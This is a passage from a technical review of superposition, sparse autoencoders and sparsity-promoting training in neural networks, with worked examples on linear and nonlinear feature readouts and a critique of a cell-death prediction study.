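In the main comparison, the mean inner product falls from 0.160 with 600 latents to 0.082 with 4,096. The SAE with 600 latents stands in for the CNN, whose own feature directions are unknown. But that SAE also had a much weaker sparsity penalty, 50 instead of 800, so the fall can't be attributed to the number of latents alone. Among the SAEs with a penalty of 800, the mean inner product falls from 0.104 with 1,024 latents to 0.082 with 4,096, then rises back to 0.104 with 8,192.

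The penalty had a larger effect than the dictionary size. With 4,096 latents throughout, raising λ from 200 to 3,200 nearly halved the mean inner product, from 0.099 to 0.052, but tripled the unexplained variance to 0.72. (Park and colleagues used this setting for their interpretability analyses, in which single latents responded to recognisable structures such as the nuclear envelope.) So the table is stronger evidence that a sparser objective spreads the directions apart than that a bigger dictionary does.

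A low mean inner product is weak evidence that features are separated, because random directions also have one. In 512 dimensions, the inner product of two random directions averages about 0.035 in absolute value and zero when signs are kept. Every SAE in the table has a higher mean than either.

More than half of the latents in the largest SAE were never used, so it had fewer working latents than the SAEs half its size. Dead latents complicate any measure based on decoder directions. Borobia and colleagues point out that a dead latent still has a direction, so it affects the geometry without changing what the SAE computes.

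None of the SAEs matched the CNN's probe accuracy, though the largest came within half a percentage point. This is only weak evidence against them, because the CNN was trained to separate these groups and an SAE discards part of the CNN's activations. But evidence that the SAEs give better distances has to come from properties that the CNN was not trained to predict.

### Cell death as a test

Park and colleagues chose cell death as this property. It was a good choice because dead cells are marked by a fourth stain, which the CNN never received. They calculated each image's death rate as the share of the nuclear area that this stain marked. If distances between vectors reflect biology, images whose vectors lie close together should have similar death rates.

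They tested this in three ways, always within a single mutation line so that differences between mutations could not produce the result. First, they divided the standard deviation of death rates among each image's 5 to 25 nearest neighbours by the standard deviation for the whole line. This ratio was significantly lower for SAE vectors than for CNN vectors in all three lines. They also computed Moran's I, a statistic from geography that is high when neighbouring points have similar values, and it was higher for the SAEs. Larger dictionaries did better on both measures.

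The third test used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict death rates. For the LRRK2 line, the share of variance explained (R²) rose from 0.288 with CNN vectors to 0.345 with vectors from the largest SAE. Prediction improved for all three mutations and in all eight repetitions with different random seeds. The gain seems real but modest, and about two thirds of the variance remains unexplained.

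The cause is much less certain. One likely contributor is the order of operations. Park and colleagues averaged over all positions to get a single vector per image. For the CNN they averaged the activations directly, but for the SAE they computed the latents at each position and then averaged those. The second procedure can keep information that the first loses. Suppose half of the positions in one image have the activation (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), while every position in another image has (0.5, 0.5). The average activations are identical, but a latent that responds only to the amount by which the first number exceeds 0.6 has an average of 0.2 in the first image and zero in the second. Dying cells may well occupy a few positions and leave the rest unchanged, so this information could easily help predict death rates. Any nonlinear function applied before averaging could capture some of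 it, even if the function doesn't separate features and has no more than 512 outputs.

The regression did not need a wide input either. To make the comparison fair, Park and colleagues reduced both kinds of vector to 250 dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. The better predictions came from these 250 numbers per image, fewer than half the CNN's 512. Park and colleagues used the wide SAE to produce these numbers, but the experiment doesn't show that it was necessary.

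The CNN's weakness at predicting cell death may also come more from its training than from its width. Its loss function rewards similar vectors for all images from the same group, which tends to erase differences within the group, including differences in death rate. In the extreme, all examples of a class end up at a single point, the "variability collapse" described in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023). Park and colleagues cite that work for its account of how networks pack many classes into few dimensions, but their network had only four classes and 512 dimensions. Packing classes becomes a problem only when the number of classes exceeds the number of dimensions plus one, here 513.

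Two of their own results suggest that something other than width mattered. They compared the last three layers of the CNN before its final projection, all 512 wide. In the last of these, the R² for cell death dropped sharply, and so did the effective rank, a measure of how many directions share the variance. They call this dimensional collapse, and it happened without any narrowing. Rescaling every CNN vector to length 1, a much simpler operation than an SAE, also improved the prediction of cell death without changing the width, probably because it removed differences in how densely the cells had grown.

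### The missing comparisons

As a control, Park and colleagues shuffled the death rates among the images and repeated the regression. This shows that the vectors predict cell death better than chance, but not why the SAE vectors predict it better than the CNN vectors. Explaining that difference would have required two comparisons they did not make, one with a random expansion of the same size and one with an objective that encourages separate features at the original width.

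The random expansion would be an SAE with random encoder weights, adjusted to have about as many active latents as the trained SAE, with its outputs averaged in the same way. If it predicted cell death equally well, the gain would come from the nonlinear step, the sparsity or the larger number of outputs, and there would be no reason to credit the separation of features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), whom Park and colleagues cite, included a similar control in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. They trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 features from different random starts and measured how well the units of one network matched those of the other. With 16 or 32 neurons per network, SAE latents matched far better than neurons did, though with 8 they matched worse. They also scored randomly initialised SAEs of identical architecture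 to check whether extra dimensions and sparsity alone could explain the improvement.

This matters because partly random SAEs can do surprisingly well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a language model's activations while fixing either the directions or the activation patterns at random values, or keeping the directions close to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single latents track known concepts. A gain in R² of 0.057 could plausibly remain if trained parts were similarly replaced with random ones.

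To make the comparison at fixed width, one could, for example, retrain the CNN with a sparsity penalty on its 512 activations. Elhage and colleagues expected such a penalty to reduce superposition at least a little with almost no loss of performance. One could also train an SAE with just 512 latents and average its outputs over positions as before. Expansion would be unnecessary for this purpose if either method matched the SAE with 8,192 latents, but the case for it would be much stronger than it is now if both fell well short.

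The best existing evidence that width itself matters is the trend across dictionary sizes, since all the SAEs share the nonlinear step and the averaging. But at the same λ of 800, the SAE with 1,024 latents left 73% of the variance unexplained and the one with 8,192 left 30%, so the larger SAEs may have organised the images better because they reconstructed the activations more accurately. Their directions were not further apart. The largest SAE, which Park and colleagues chose for the regression, has a higher mean inner product than the one half its size. Isolating the effect of width would require adjusting λ for each dictionary until all of them reconstructed the activations equally well, and then comparing their predictions of cell death.

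## Recovering overlapping features with a nonlinear readout

The minimum cross-talk derived earlier applies to linear readouts. If few features are active at once, a nonlinear readout can use this sparsity to recover features whose directions overlap, in some cases exactly. The results below assume the feature directions are known, since estimating them from activations is a separate, harder problem.

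### Two features in one dimension

In the earlier example of two features in a single dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, and a ReLU readout errs only when both features are active. If each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, this happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for each feature is p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p). As Shi and colleagues show, the share of variance that the readout explains is therefore

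R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 when each feature is active on a tenth of inputs and 0.99 when each is active on a hundredth.

The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. The factor of 1/2 balances two errors. When f₁ is active alone, the estimate is p + 1/2 instead of 1, and when f₂ is active alone, it is p − 1/2 instead of 0. A larger factor would shrink the first error and enlarge the second. The linear R² is 1/2 for every p because f₁ and f₂ each account for half of the variance of h. The ReLU readout does better when features are rare because it errs only when both are active, whereas the linear readout makes a large error even when only one is. Above p = 1/3, the linear readout has the higher R².

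The low linear score reflects errors in estimating the features' strengths more than errors in detecting which features are present. If at most one feature is active, h is 1, 0 or −1, and the rule "f₁ is present when h exceeds 1/2" makes no mistakes. Borobia and colleagues make the general point that when features outnumber dimensions, no linear readout recovers every strength exactly, but a threshold on a linear reading can still identify which features are active. A low R² from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a feature.

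The example also shows why training would produce overlapping features. A layer that represented f₁ alone and treated f₂ as always absent would have a total squared error of p. Sharing the dimension reduces the error to 2p², which is fifty times smaller when p is 1%.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and their strengths are zero or positive. If only feature 1 is active, with strength t, the dot products of the activation vector with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative dot products to zero and leaves t unchanged, so the recovery is exact at any strength.

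The ReLU readout starts to fail when two features are active. Strengths of (1, 0.4, 0) give readings of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the readout underestimates feature 1 and misses feature 2. No other function of the second reading alone could reliably recover feature 2, because that reading is also −0.1 when only feature 1 is active, at strength 0.2.

A readout that compares the three readings can still recover both strengths. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the activation vector unchanged. If at least one feature is absent, the correct strengths are the ones whose smallest value is zero. To find them, the readout subtracts the smallest reading from each reading and multiplies the result by 2/3. In the example, this gives (0.8 + 0.7) × 2/3 = 1 for feature 1, (−0.1 + 0.7) × 2/3 = 0.4 for feature 2, and 0 for feature 3. This method works for all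 inputs with one or two active features, even though the three directions share two dimensions.

Inputs with all three features active cannot be recovered. Equal strengths cancel to the zero vector, and strengths of (1, 0.7, 0.4) give the same vector as (0.6, 0.3, 0). No decoder, however complicated, can tell these last two inputs apart, because it receives the same vector for both.

Retraining the layer at the same width can't remove collisions either. For any three directions in a plane, some combination c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ equals zero with at least one nonzero coefficient. If the coefficients have the same sign, as in the 120-degree arrangement, some mixture of all three features has the same representation as no features. Otherwise, the colliding inputs have fewer features active at once. With w₃ = w₁ + w₂, for example, feature 3 alone has the same representation as features 1 and 2 together.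 Training can only change which inputs collide. The 120-degree arrangement works well if the features are rare and unrelated. When each is active on 1% of inputs, all three occur together on one input in a million.

### How much width each readout needs

These small cases suggest that a layer's capacity depends on how many features are active at once and on what kind of readout is allowed. The phrase "linear representation" is often used for two different properties, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Features are linearly represented if the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, and linearly accessible if a fixed linear map also recovers their strengths. Linear accessibility requires a much wider layer than linear representation does.

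Suppose a linear readout returns each feature at full strength, and its error must stay within ε whenever at most k features are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1.

1. In the worst case, the k features that interfere most with a given readout are all active, with signs that make their contributions add up. The k largest cross-talk entries for that readout must therefore sum to at most ε in absolute value.
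2. The smallest of those k entries is at most ε/k, and no other entry is larger than that. The squares of all the entries therefore sum to at most ε² + nε²/k².
3. The minimum total cross-talk of n(n − d)/d implies that, for at least one feature, the squares sum to n/d − 1 or more.
4. Both conditions can hold only if d is at least n/(1 + ε² + nε²/k²). For very large n, this is about k²/ε².

If 13 of 4,096 features can be active together, the formula requires 560 dimensions to keep the error at or below 1/2. A layer of 512 dimensions therefore can't guarantee this accuracy for more than 12 active features.

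Garg and colleagues prove a sharper version that doesn't assume full strength. Apart from constants that depend on ε, a linear readout needs a width of at least (k²/log k) × log(n/k), and k² log n is enough. At the second width, random directions can all have overlaps below ε/k, so any k overlaps add up to less than ε. The required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

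Even linear accessibility does not require nearly orthogonal feature directions, because only the dot products between readout vectors and feature directions matter. A simplified version of a construction by Garg and colleagues adds two spare dimensions to a layer, then shifts every feature direction by 3 along one of them and every readout vector by 3 along the other. The dot products stay the same, so the readout works as before, but any two feature directions that were perpendicular now have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The longer readout vectors also pick up more noise.

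A nonlinear readout can solve a small optimisation problem for each input instead of applying a fixed linear map. Of all the sets of feature strengths that reproduce the activation vector exactly, basis pursuit selects the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The formula for three features in a plane does this when strengths can't be negative. For suitable directions, basis pursuit recovers every combination of k features exactly with a width of about k log(n/k), which grows roughly in proportion to k instead of k².

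"Suitable" usually means that the directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, which requires every combination of a few directions to have roughly the length it would have if they were orthogonal. Two different inputs with k active features each differ in at most 2k strengths, so they produce clearly different activation vectors if no combination of up to 2k directions comes close to zero. Random directions have this property with high probability at the stated width. Three directions at 120 degrees lack it for k = 2, and basis pursuit then fails if strengths can be negative. For example, features 1 and 2 at strength 1 produce the same vector as feature 3 at strength −1. If features 1 and 2 are the active ones, basis pursuit still returns feature 3, because its total absolute strength is 1 instead of 2.

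Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a million features, 100 of them active. Ignoring constants, they estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery 20,000. A typical transformer width, 4,096, lies between the two. Including the constants roughly doubles both estimates. In their simulations, nonlinear recovery began to work at about 2k ln(n/k) dimensions, or 1,840 in this example, while by the argument above, a linear readout with an error of at most 1/2 needs about 38,000. The rule from the simulations also suggests that 512 dimensions are enough to recover about 60 active features out of 4,096, five times the maximum that a linear readout could guarantee.

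Applying a ReLU to each linear reading does not close this gap. Garg and colleagues show that if features are either present or absent, a readout that adds a constant to each reading and applies an increasing function still needs a width of nearly k². Such a function preserves the order of the readings, so if no threshold separated two inputs before, none will afterward. In the one-dimensional example, the ReLU greatly improved the estimated strengths, but it still didn't distinguish two active features from none. To do better, the readout has to process the readings together.

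All of these linear limits concern the worst combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead considers one given combination when the directions are random. Interference then mostly cancels, and dot products succeed with high probability at a width proportional to k log n. For ten active features out of 4,096, an error below 1/2 and a failure rate of at most 1%, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 1,090 dimensions without noise.

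This readout improves quickly with width. We can estimate its error rate by treating the interference as Gaussian, an approximation that Vompa found accurate when failures are rare. Suppose the readout reports every feature whose dot product exceeds 1/2, and the ten active features have strength 1. It produces about 0.7 false reports per input with 512 dimensions, and about one per thousand inputs with 1,024. Doubling the width nearly eliminates these errors, even though it reduces typical interference by only about a third.

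| Readout | Width, up to constants | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map | At least (k²/log k) log(n/k); k² log n is enough | Strengths within ε for every combination of k features | Well-chosen directions; strengths from −1 to 1; the lower bound also requires n above 5k³/ε² |
| A threshold or ReLU on each linear reading | At least (k²/log k) log(n/k) | Presence or absence for every combination | Features equal to 0 or 1; k below √n |
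| Dot products with random directions | k log n is enough | Strengths within ε for a given combination, with high probability | Directions independent of which features are active; little noise |
| Basis pursuit | k log(n/k) is enough | Exact strengths for every combination | Restricted isometry; no noise for exact recovery |

Trained directions need not meet any of these conditions. Borobia and colleagues calculated the number of active features at which no linear threshold can reliably detect the worst-placed feature. In their small networks, this limit was 1 after training with the squared loss. With the fourth-power loss, it rose from 4.5 to 10.5 as the width increased to 400, but at that width it was only 18% better than for random directions. For the 40 sets of directions from real language models, the limit was between 4 and 40 active features lower than for random directions. These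 limits apply only to the worst-placed feature, so typical features may be much easier to read.

### Explaining away

Sparse inference has an advantage because once one feature accounts for part of the vector, that part no longer counts as evidence for other features. The English contract at (0.6, 0.8) gives a reading of 1 for legal text and a false reading of 0.6 for French. Matching pursuit first selects the feature with the strongest reading and subtracts its contribution from the vector. Here it subtracts legal text at strength 1, which leaves (0, 0), so the French reading drops to zero.

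Statisticians call this explaining away. Evidence for one cause lowers the estimate of another that could have produced the same observation. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely. The wet roof is not direct evidence about the sprinkler, but it makes the sprinkler less likely because rain would account for the wet grass.

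A sparse autoencoder usually has to do this in one pass. For each latent, its encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with a fixed vector, adds a constant, and applies a function such as ReLU. A constant of −0.6 would suppress the false French reading on the contract, but it would also reduce a true reading from 1 to 0.4. The readout vector (1, −0.75) avoids that problem by subtracting three quarters of the second number, but it does this even when no legal text is present. On a noisy activation vector of (0.6, −0.8) it returns 1.2, although neither feature can make the second number negative and there is no interference to correct.

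The difficulty can remain without noise, for example when three features have directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ in a plane. When features 1 and 2 are active, moving the activation vector parallel to w₁ changes f₁ but not f₂. When features 2 and 3 are active, f₂ stays constant only for movements parallel to w₃. An encoder output that depends on one dot product stays constant along the same direction everywhere, so it can't equal f₂ in both cases. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version for two or more active features in a layer with fewer dimensions than features. A one-pass encoder of this kind can't recover the features exactly on all inputs, even if the directions allow exact sparse recovery. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads the computation of inference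 over many inputs by learning a single rule for them.

Vafaii and colleagues extend the result to probabilities. With Gaussian noise and features that are either present or absent, one dot product can't give the exact probability of a feature whose direction partly overlaps another's. This holds for the French and legal directions, even though a linear readout separates them perfectly when there is no noise. The result covers most common SAE types but not TopK SAEs, which keep only the K strongest readings for each input, so their latents compete. This competition is crude, since a TopK encoder that uses plain dot products would discard the false French reading on the contract with K = 1 but keep it at 0.6 with K = 2.

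O'Neill and colleagues compared ways of recovering feature strengths on artificial data with 16 features, three of them active, in eight dimensions. Every method was given the true feature directions. The strengths from an encoder with an extra hidden layer had a nearly 10% higher correlation with the true strengths than those from a one-pass encoder. The best results came from starting with the one-pass encoder's strengths and then optimising them for each input.

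Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested larger problems, with between 50 and 10,000 features, and included combinations of features that were absent from the training data. When per-input sparse inference was given the true feature directions, the strengths it recovered predicted with about 97% accuracy whether one feature exceeded 0.5 on the new combinations. Linear probes were trained with the true strengths, but with 10,000 features their estimates correlated below 0.1 with the true values. This is strong evidence that the activations contained information that the linear probes missed.

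Better inference helps much less if the directions are wrong. Vafaii and colleagues review experiments that refined the latents of SAEs already trained on language models. Reconstruction improved, but the latents were hardly better at predicting known concepts.

### What the wider code adds

In all these examples, the readout turns d numbers into n estimated strengths, one for each feature, so its output is wider than its input. It separates the features by assuming that few are active and using a nonlinear procedure to find them. The additional outputs alone would not separate them, because a linear map from 512 dimensions to 4,096 outputs is still subject to the same minimum cross-talk.

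*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as a learned approximation to sparse inference. The SAE's latents match the best sparse code only if its encoder is flexible enough and training has found the right parameters. An SAE cannot restore a distinction that the activations have lost, so expanding the representation after the network is trained works only if that training kept the relevant inputs apart in the narrow layer.

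The network's later layers may not benefit from the same procedure. A researcher can run basis pursuit on stored activations, but a neuron in the next layer usually applies one function to one weighted sum, like a one-pass encoder. If the neuron has to detect a feature reliably in every combination, the width requirement of nearly k² applies to it too. Several layers could in principle carry out the repeated corrections of sparse inference, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement such algorithms. It is unknown how far language models do this.

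## Training for sparsity at a fixed width

Researchers can train a layer of the same width to have less overlap between features, or to have neurons that each respond to fewer features, instead of separating the features afterwards. Most attempts encourage sparsity, whereas disentanglement methods encourage statistical independence. Attempts to train for sparsity usually have to work against the network's main objective, which often favours overlap.

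### Why ordinary training produces overlap

Elhage and colleagues mapped the conditions for overlap in the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Each feature was active with probability p, at a strength between 0 and 1. The loss was the first feature's squared error plus I times the second's, where I, the second feature's importance, ranged from 0.1 to 10. The network could represent only one feature or represent both in opposite directions.

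If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its average value, the loss is the feature's variance times its importance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). If the features share the dimension, the ReLU readout is again wrong only when both are active. Each estimate is then too low by the smaller of the two strengths, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. When the features are equally important, sharing is better if p is below 4/7, or about 57%. When the second is only a tenth as important, sharing is better only if p is below 16%, because it adds errors to an important feature to represent an unimportant one.

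At the crossover, the best length for the second feature's direction jumps from 0 to 1, which explains why superposition appears suddenly rather than gradually. Elhage and colleagues found the same abrupt boundary when they trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity.

With three features in two dimensions, two must share a dimension if the network is to represent all three. Sharing raises the loss least when the two least important features share, so a sufficiently important third feature gets its own dimension. But these calculations compare only a few candidate arrangements. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without a bias and found another arrangement. When both features are important and usually active, both can point in the same direction with a length of about 0.71, and the network then outputs the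 average of the two strengths for each feature.

Scherlis and colleagues give a corresponding condition, based on kurtosis, for a network that computes a sum of squares instead of reconstructing its input. The cutoff is different, but features are again more likely to share dimensions when they are rare.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, extended the analysis to 10,000 equally important, independent features, with 50 active on an average input. They calculated that the best layer always represents more features than it has dimensions, and their trained networks did so at every width they plotted. A simple exchange shows why a layer without overlap can't be optimal here. Suppose each represented feature has its own dimension and the network drops the rest. Now place one of the dropped features opposite a represented one. Nothing changes in the other dimensions,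 and since each feature is active on only 0.5% of inputs, the loss from this pair falls by more than 99%. (If the two features always occurred together, the exchange would gain nothing.)

Ordinary training also discards features, so a missing feature is not necessarily the result of a sparsity penalty. In narrow layers, the networks of Guo and colleagues represented some features with vectors of substantial length and the rest with vectors close to zero, even though the features were identical. The networks represented every feature only above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

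### What an L1 penalty removes

The simplest penalty, L1, adds λ times the sum of the absolute activations to the loss. Unlike the length of the activation vector, this sum depends on how a feature lines up with the neurons. For each unit of feature strength, a direction of length 1 adds 1 to the sum if it lies along a single neuron, but 2 if it is spread evenly over four neurons, because each neuron then contributes 1/2. The penalty therefore favours features that have their own neuron.

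It also puts a price on representing a feature at all. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues use the same direction to write a feature and to read it, so a direction of length w returns the feature at w² times its true strength. For a feature aligned with one neuron, the average loss when it is active is

I(1 − w²)²/3 + λw/2,

ignoring interference and the bias. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. The best w is zero unless the importance I exceeds about 1.4λ. For a feature spread over four neurons, the threshold doubles to about 2.8λ. Just above the threshold, the best length is 0.82, so the network returns the feature at only two thirds of its strength. Rarity makes no difference to the threshold, since the network pays both costs only when the feature is active.

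Elhage and colleagues likewise describe the penalty as removing features below a threshold of importance, especially those that don't line up with neurons. This gets rid of superposition, but only because the layer represents fewer features. The penalty doesn't target overlap itself. It is no higher for two features in opposite directions on one neuron than for the same features on separate neurons, so it removes their overlap only by removing one of them.

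How well this works probably depends on the features. If their importance declines steadily, as in several of the toy models, some value of λ keeps about as many features as the layer has neurons. If all features are rare and equally important, the calculation suggests that they cross the threshold almost together, so a slightly stronger penalty could take the layer from representing many overlapping features to representing none. In either case, the surviving features are easier to read, but the loss is higher because some features are missing and the rest are represented more weakly.

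### Cross-entropy and mixed neurons

Bricken and colleagues gave up on sparse training because neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one neuron could be active at a time. A small example shows how the training objective can produce this result.

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose a model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Each input has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines the next token.

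If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss because it carries more information. A neuron that fires half the time reduces the initial loss of ln 4, about 1.39, by 0.69, whereas one that fires a quarter of the time reduces it by only 0.56.

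This kind of mixing is worse for interpretability than superposition. Features A and B produce identical activations, so no readout or dictionary could separate them afterwards. In superposition, the features' directions overlap but often preserve the distinction.

The example still depends on a shortage of neurons, though. With two neurons, one for A and one for B, the model can't tell C from D and has a loss of 0.35. Mixed neurons do better here as well. If one fires for A and B and the other for A and C, the four features produce four different patterns and the loss is zero. With three neurons, one each for A, B and C, the loss is also zero, because silence identifies D. Cross-entropy then no longer favours mixing, and a slight sparsity penalty would favour the dedicated neurons, which have an average of 0.75 active per input against 1 for the mixed pair. (Networks can have mixed neurons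 even with neurons to spare, but this example doesn't explain them.)

Allowing only one active neuron makes the shortage extreme. A layer of 512 neurons then has only 512 possible choices of active neuron, while allowing eight gives about 10¹⁷ combinations. The failure of one-hot training is therefore weak evidence against milder sparsity. More broadly, Bricken and colleagues expected models trained with cross-entropy to favour many mixed features over fewer clean ones, and did not believe that architectural changes could make a language model fully monosemantic.

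Bricken and colleagues did not extend this conclusion to other losses. If the model in the example minimised the squared error of its four token probabilities, both one-neuron solutions would have a loss of 1/2. With s distinguishable states, this loss is 1 − s/4 however the features are divided among them, so it does not favour a mixed neuron. They add that squared error can even favour clean neurons when some features matter more than others, which is one reason they were willing to train SAEs with it.

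Raising the exponent of the error changes the sharing in another way. An interference of 0.8 on one reading has the same total square, 0.64, as an interference of 0.4 on each of four readings. But the fourth powers total 0.41 for the one reading and 0.10 for the four, so a fourth-power loss favours many small errors over a few large ones. This fits the experiments of Borobia and colleagues, in which the fourth-power loss removed nearly all avoidable cross-talk without losing any features. However, the features divided the layer's dimensions almost equally, which is the opposite of a few features having neurons of their own.

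### Limiting which neurons fire

In 2022, before anyone fitted SAEs to language models, Nelson Elhage and others tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing the activation function. Their softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each activation by its softmax, which is e raised to that activation, divided by the sum of the same exponential over all neurons in the layer. In a layer with two neurons, activations of 3 and 1 become about 2.6 and 0.1, while two activations of 3 become 1.5 each. SoLU therefore shrinks a feature spread over several neurons but leaves one concentrated on a single neuron almost intact.

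But a small activation can still carry information, and later layers can amplify it. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) notes that SoLU's inventors warned that it might hide mixed neurons instead of eliminating them.

The loss of performance also varies widely. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU to small image classifiers. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in networks with inverted bottlenecks, which widen the representation inside each block and then narrow it again. It fell by about 1% in networks modelled on ConvNeXt, a newer design. They took this to mean that the first group relied on interference. However, changing the normalisation method in the inverted bottlenecks reduced the loss of accuracy to 17%, so the drop does not measure superposition alone.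 SoLU also made the channels of one affected network more similar to each other, which means that overlap increased by Hollard and colleagues' measure.

Strictly limiting the number of active neurons has given much better results. Korznikov and colleagues trained five-layer language models on simple children's stories and kept only the K largest activations in each MLP layer (the part of a transformer that processes every position separately). Their main model had 8,192 neurons per MLP layer, and only eight could fire at once.

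To measure how clean the neurons were, they showed another language model the contexts that most strongly activated a neuron and asked it to describe the neuron. That model then used the description to distinguish ten new contexts in which the neuron fired from ten in which it did not. Over 100 neurons, the average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.667 for a model of the same width without the limit, where guessing would score 0.5. They also inspected 20 neurons by hand and found that each responded to a recognisable concept, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

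This comparison at equal width, which Park and colleagues' study lacked, is strong evidence that a sparsity constraint alone can make neurons cleaner. Because these were also language models, the result counts against the pessimism of 2023. The scores may still overstate how clean the neurons are, because the test sampled active contexts in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired. Elhage and colleagues found neurons in toy models whose strongest activations came almost entirely from one feature, while their weaker ones came from several. Children's stories may also contain few enough features for 8,192 neurons to cover most of them.

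At a fixed width, the limit made the neurons cleaner but the predictions somewhat worse. A model without the limit matched the sparse model's loss with only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. For sparse models, a fitted formula suggests that reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss unchanged.

Cleaner neurons did not remove interference from the rest of the network. Each neuron writes its output along a direction in the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer. That vector had only 256 dimensions here, so if all 8,192 output directions have length 1, their root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.06. The next layer therefore still receives overlapping signals, although at most eight neurons in each MLP layer contribute to them at a time.

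### Limiting the connections

Training can also restrict the weights. In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. A feature direction spread over many channels needs many weights to write and many more to read. Storing a concept on one or two channels uses fewer of the few weights available.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network, so the results don't come from weight sparsity alone.

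They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training data. The circuit for closing strings had 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

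Gao and colleagues also used the circuits to predict mistakes. The circuit for nested lists averaged a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal. The full model did make errors on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than circuit size, because a small circuit could give the right answers without working the way the full model does.

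Neurons in these models were more selective, and some responded to a single concept throughout the training data. In harder tasks, however, concepts were still spread over several components that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues did not measure interference between known features. Features probably share fewer components in smaller circuits, but circuit size doesn't show how much the remaining directions overlap.

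Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser in a model of fixed size gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. When they instead kept the number of nonzero weights constant and widened the layers, both the circuits and the loss improved. They suggest that much wider layers, closer in size to the largest SAEs, might separate the concepts that are still mixed. Weight sparsity thus helps at a fixed width, but it works best when the layers are also widened.

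Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because current chips handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed both problems.

The approach has nevertheless made finer analysis possible. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Because this result concerns single connections, it is further evidence that sparse weights make a network's computation easier to follow, whether or not its feature directions are orthogonal.

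### Training with sparse autoencoders attached

The mixed approach proposed in 2022 leaves some superposition in place but makes it easier to decode. One way is to train the network and its SAEs together, with a loss that adds each SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity penalty to the network's prediction error. Gradient descent then also adjusts the network so that the SAEs can reconstruct its activations more accurately and sparsely. The reconstruction error must be measured relative to the size of the activations, or training could reduce the error just by shrinking them.

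A small trial used a four-layer model with 64 dimensions, trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. With the same number of active latents, new SAEs fitted after joint training generally preserved more of the model's predictions than SAEs fitted to an ordinary model. The improvement was less reliable in one layer. The model's own loss was slightly lower, possibly because the extra penalties reduced overfitting on the small dataset.

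The activations evidently became easier to describe with a few latents. Interference may have fallen, but joint training could also have improved the same scores by merging features that often occur together into a single latent. The trial found no sign of such merging, though it had no known features to check against. It also did not show that individual neurons became cleaner.

### Training against attacks

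Interference also makes a network easier to attack. If the readout for one feature overlaps slightly with many others, an attacker can add a small amount of each of those features to the input, choosing the signs so that the false signals add up. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, should therefore discourage overlap.

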